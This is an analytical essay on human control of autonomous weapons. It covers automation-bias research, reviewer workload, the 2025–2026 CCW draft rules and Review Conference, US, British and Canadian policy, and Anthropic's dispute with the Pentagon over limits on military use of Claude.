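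These figures don't show how long anyone examined a particular target. Faster delivery could even leave more time for checking if the number of targets stayed the same. But if R reviewers each work M minutes a day and share N targets equally, each target gets

RM / N

minutes of one person's time. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 7,200 minutes between them. (These numbers are invented.) That allows 72 minutes each for 100 targets, about seven minutes for 1,000 and 43 seconds for 10,000. Nobody has to order a careless review for the last of these to happen.

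### Why people go along

More time helps operators only if it brings new information. Holbrook's participants could look at the picture for as long as they liked, and most still deferred to the robot. The Patriot crew would have benefited from waiting because the Tornado's path was about to change. The munition's operator might gain little from another minute with the same grey picture of a tractor, but a second camera angle could help a great deal.

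An independent source must also draw on different data from the source it is used to check. A reviewer who checks a name on a target list against the database that produced the list will repeat any mistake in that database. Adding a second person may help little if both are looking at the same misleading screen.

Screens can also hide the computer's uncertainty, because a symbol for "missile" can look the same whether the aircraft fits the computer's criteria very well or barely. Trabucco writes in Just Security that interfaces that conceal uncertainty or restrict the override make intervention more symbolic than substantive.

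The pressure to agree with the machine depends partly on what happens if the operator refuses and the machine is right. A Patriot crew that ignores a real anti-radiation missile may die. With the loitering munition, the only risk in refusing is usually that a tank escapes, so the operator should find it easier to hold fire. But an army could easily remove that advantage by treating each refusal as a failure that the operator has to explain.

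Good software can make people less careful. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose, for illustration, that software wrongly selects 2 per cent of vehicles and the operator misses 40 per cent of those errors, so the weapon wrongly strikes 0.8 per cent of vehicles. If better software halves its errors but the operator now misses 90 per cent of them, the weapon wrongly strikes 0.9 per cent. A large enough improvement in the software would outweigh the loss of attention, but an army can't assume that better software will improve the combined performance of software and crew.

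### Better design or a real decision

Trabucco thinks operators may have the least control of anyone, so she wants policy to use the earlier stages to make up for their limitations. The findings of the Tornado inquiry offer considerable support for this. Narrower criteria in the computer, a cockpit warning about the transponder or a different route home might each have saved the crew without requiring more of a lieutenant who had one minute to decide.

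ICRAC draws nearly the opposite conclusion from research on how people supervise machines. It wants weapons designed to be "incapable" of operating without meaningful human control. It also wants people to think actively about every attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely effects. Bode and Watts similarly call the interaction between person and machine the decisive element of control. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system works, understand the situation, and can question the machine's choices.

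The evidence supports part of each view. An operator without time or independent information adds little protection, and an army that relies on that operator may be more dangerous than one that admits nobody is checking. This is a good reason to fix the design, but it doesn't show that design can replace a human decision at deployment. The Patriot crew also lacked facts about that night's air traffic that the system's designers could not have supplied.

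ICRAC's demand is too strict for missile defences such as Phalanx, but much more reasonable for the loitering munition near the town. The munition's makers could prevent it from diving until an operator has received a clear picture and had time to study it. An army that can't provide those conditions shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard when it decides whether to launch.

### Remedies and their measured effects

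The best evidence that training helps is the comparison between cadets and civilians, which suggests that wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often. A trial that randomly assigned soldiers to different courses would provide much stronger evidence. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm if it left people more familiar with the technology but no better at noticing its mistakes.

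After the 2003 accidents, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control" in Patriot, which would mean changing the software, displays and training, SpaceNews reported. According to Bode and Watts, crews received slightly longer but not substantially different training. A decade later, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still considered the training inadequate for complex engagements.

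Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the label gave cadets no real help. The result suggests that trained people will use information about reliability, and that a false assurance from a manufacturer could mislead them. It doesn't show how people would respond if a screen displayed the software's estimated uncertainty about each target.

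Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. However, participants in their own study had to answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their minds. Forming an opinion first probably helps only when a person has enough information to defend it.

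Requiring a second authority to approve each shot can prevent a crew from firing in time. After the friendly-fire accidents, Patriot crews needed specific permission from an air force controller. Hawley said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly.

None of these studies measures the effect of workload limits, but a limit can be calculated from review times. If a proper review takes ten minutes, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle at most 720 targets a day, and fewer if they take breaks. An army could stop approving targets each day once it reached that number. It could also insert known false targets, such as recorded pictures of tractors labelled as tanks, into exercises and count how many the operators reject. If the pictures, time limits and workloads were realistic, the count would show the army, before it relies on the operators, whether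 they add any protection.

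## What states and draft treaty rules require at each stage

Existing treaty law binds states at two stages. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, and people who plan or decide upon an attack must take the precautions in Article 57. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none requires armies to test their operators by slipping false targets into exercises. Anything more detailed comes from national policy or from the text that states have been drafting in Geneva.

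### One principle, two readings

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, and the United States helped draft them. One principle concerns human-machine interaction, meaning the ways people direct, supervise or limit a weapon. States agreed that this interaction may occur "at various stages of the life cycle" and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with humanitarian law.

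"Various stages" could mean whichever stages a state prefers, or several stages together. On the first reading, a state might put most of its effort into design and leave little to the people who use the weapon. On the second, a state could not use good design to excuse a careless launch.

Israel is closer to the first reading. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the GGE's last session, in September 2026, its delegation said that people might exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. In March, more than 70 states had backed the second reading by supporting a binding standard of human control throughout the life cycle, from development to use.

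The ICRC's position is narrower than either. Its delegation told the September session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This seems the best reading of the principle, because its purpose is lawful use and designers don't know those circumstances. This reading could also allow a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, if the person who launched it could foresee and limit what it would do.

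### The draft text and its definition

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), had been revising a draft with states since 2024. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was the starting point for its final year. The draft had changed at every stage by the time the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, a date given in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

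| What the clause covers | December 2025 | By the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention | Depends on what the weapon is capable of, with an exception for targets that people chose themselves |
| Design stage: making and selling | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | Deleted |
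| Design stage: legal review | States "should" conduct it | States "must" conduct it |
| Deployment stage: human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Deployment stage: limits on use | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements missing from the chair's proposal |
| Deployment stage: targets | Military objects only | Restriction dropped by July |

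Under the December definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The definition therefore covers the loitering munition, even though people wrote its target profile. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added this point to reassure states that feared the word "identify" would narrow the definition.

According to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded several understandings on 4 September before the group adopted the definition. One was that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of the purpose its designers had in mind. States had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A maker therefore can't avoid the definition by describing a drone's autonomous mode as a backup for when the enemy jams its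 radio.

The exception applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined a specific target or group of targets. The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. A category such as "tanks", from which the weapon picks its own targets, does not qualify. Norway had earlier given the example of one convoy of enemy tanks moving down one road. The definition would not cover missiles fired at that convoy, but it would cover a munition that searches an area for any tank.

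States argued about whether it was enough for people to choose the target. On 31 August, the chair had proposed that people must also determine the moment of engagement. Israel objected the next morning, according to the United Nations transcript, that people have already made the critical judgement once they have chosen the target. China pointed out that operators of some weapons used since the First World War can't know when the weapons will go off, so the requirement would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Norway wanted people to determine the circumstances of the engagement, and Singapore replied that nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do.

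The dispute was partly about civilians who arrive near a target after it has been chosen. If the exception depends only on who chose the target, the new rules would not cover a missile that flies for an hour towards a chosen bridge, even though a bus may reach the bridge first. Article 57 would still apply to the missile. Singapore's suggestion was probably the most workable, because people would only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account.

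### Duties before use

The December text sets out duties for the period before deployment, some of which continue throughout the weapon's life. States should carry out legal reviews and review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. They should test the weapon, including with realistic simulations of its use, and train and instruct commanders and operators so that they understand what it can and can't do. States should also take measures against unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and against automation bias.

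These duties would cover several of the earlier failures with the munition that killed the farm workers. A data set of mostly tanks in open desert is arguably biased, and the commander's training should have covered the munition's confusion of tractors with tanks. If the company retrained the software to fix this confusion, the change would probably need a review.

The clause on automation bias is much weaker. States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible", but the text doesn't specify any measure or result, so an army could add one lecture to a training course and argue that it had complied. A separate clause on accountability recommends understandable interfaces, which might help more.

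The draft wording on weapons reviews became firmer during 2026. In January, Human Rights Watch objected that the December text introduced all the duties with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", although many states already have a legal duty to review weapons. By 4 September, the paragraph on reviews used "must". Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, then stated for the record that such wording binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. On that reading, "must" adds little for states that have no existing duty to review weapons.

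Revisions weakened the draft's design-stage rules more than they strengthened them. The December text would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. The chair removed this paragraph from the draft he circulated on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The main duties left at the design stage are to examine a weapon and explain it, and there is no clear duty not to build an unlawful one.

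Human Rights Watch had criticised a different deletion in January. The December text omitted an earlier version's call for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Human Rights Watch wanted the passage restored because it considered those qualities essential to meaningful control.

By July, much of the earlier requirement had returned among the life-cycle duties. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the new requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. This requirement concerned the weapon's operation and functioning, whereas the earlier one concerned its effects and the people using it. An engineer may be able to explain how a munition scores a tractor as a possible target without knowing what the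 munition will do around a particular town during the harvest.

On 3 September the chair kept disputed terms in this part of the text and added an explanation of them. He also softened a related duty. A state would have to ensure only that people can understand a weapon, since it can't easily ensure that they do. A clear manual that the commander never opened might satisfy this requirement, so the new wording is a poor substitute for checking what the commander knows at launch.

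### Duties during an operation

The December text's rules on using a weapon begin with prohibitions, most of which repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The most useful one forbids using autonomous weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects, as the law requires, "in the circumstances of their use". A weapons review can't determine in advance whether they can do so in every place an army might send the weapon.

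The text then calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control and lists measures by which states should ensure it:

- A responsible chain of command must be in place, and a human must assess the legal obligations.
- The people responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during use.
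- People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must be able to destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon must stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

The text uses firmer wording for design. States must take the prohibitions and these measures into account when they design and develop a weapon, so the munition would need its area lock and timer.

None of the measures requires a person to approve each target or a radio link to the weapon, because a mechanism that disables the weapon is accepted in place of an operator's command. The two-hour search around the town has a perimeter, a time limit and a type of target, and the munition ditches at the end, so a critic would have to argue that the commander couldn't adequately anticipate the effects. That argument is strong around a town, but the text sets no maximum area or duration that would settle it.

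Earlier drafts had stricter wording on human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025, the draft described such control only as "needed". Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition, so that a weapon without human control would be unlawful for that reason alone.

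In September 2026, the phrase "human judgement and control" in the draft text became "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because it thought the old order suggested continuing human control over the weapon's operation. The new order can mean that the judgement must be human but the machine can provide some of the control, for example through a software lock. Greece accepted the change because the proposed text made clear that humans exercise the control. Panama and Canada had preferred the original wording.

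Under another proposal, people would have kept the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defences, which may have only seconds to respond. On the last day, Türkiye recorded its view that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control in every phase.

These changes made the text more compatible with a human decision at activation and weakened its support for requiring approval of each target. They don't make control at the design stage sufficient. Canada, for example, supported indirect control and control before an attack, but insisted that the text keep the human role in deciding how much control each case needs.

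States also disagreed about whether the listed measures are compulsory. Canada did not consider them existing obligations, or think that all of them had to be met together. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details varying by case. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned essential safeguards into options. The ICRC and several states also asked the chair to put the number of engagements back on the list. A commander launching ten munitions with one order would then have to decide how many strikes that order permits.

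The ICRC considered the July draft good enough to begin treaty negotiations but wanted two additions. The first, which it had already proposed, would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that can be targeted while it carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The second would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations. Its concerns included soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.

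Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed to the final report, but few of the states seeking a treaty got what they wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, while a commentator for the Lieber Institute thought it did little more than restate existing humanitarian law.

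### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties, was to make the next decision. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Jurist reported that during the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

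Russia and the United States, two of the most important military powers, were not among the supporters. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the position Russia gave at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but it wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria argued at the same meeting that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes.

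The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this affected the final night of the talks. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

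The conference gave the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide later whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

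The GGE can now draft an instrument and not only its elements, so Switzerland has a point. But the decision that allowed this created no new duty at any stage, and a commander who plans a search in 2027 will still have to work from Article 57 and national rules.

### The American directive

The most detailed national policy discussed in Geneva is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive's latest revision to January 2023, and in May 2026 the Lieber Institute still described that revision as the basis of American policy.

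The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use of force. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control. The directive has no general rule that a person must approve each attack.

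US policy places its strictest procedural checks before deployment. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area its users intend, and that it will stop or ask an operator for input if it cannot.

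Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this senior review. Phalanx would normally qualify, but the loitering munition would not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

At deployment, the directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, so they cannot rely on its design alone. Once senior officials had approved the munition for fielding, a commander could launch it without asking them again. The directive requires strict approval at the design stage, but the duty at deployment is flexible and gives the commander no fixed limit on a search around a town.

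The Lieber Institute reads the American standard as requiring that commanders and operators be able to intervene and override the weapon when necessary. This reading is hard to apply to every weapon the directive covers, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that need no further operator intervention after activation and treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset.

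In Geneva, the United States has opposed any single threshold for human control. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argues that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would hamper US forces against enemies who ignore them. It also says that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons remain accountable in any case.

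The flexibility sensibly allows for differences between weapons and settings. The Lieber Institute notes that a defensive system against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a complex urban area. But a commander can't tell from the word "appropriate" how much more the munition needs. The institute's commentary recommends minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions, and predicts that without them human judgement will become a formality in some conflicts.

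### Britain and Canada

Britain sees control as a function of the whole system by which a state directs its armed forces. At the September session, its delegation described human control as one part of a broader set of controls on the weapon, how people use it and its surroundings. It warned against focusing on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle. But it also cited Article 57 and said people must judge the expected effects and the military advantage. The other controls put that judgement into practice.

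Canada puts more weight on having a person decide what control a particular attack requires. That person might choose direct or indirect control, exercised before or during the attack. For a ship's missile defence, they might check the airspace and then switch the system on, while for the munition near the town they might wait for a picture of each vehicle.

### A supplier that wanted limits

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances from the government that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use", while an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California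 found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) dates that request to 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). iPRAW had observed that the seller of an autonomous weapon can't guarantee how the buyer's forces will control it, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier may face serious consequences for trying to set conditions.
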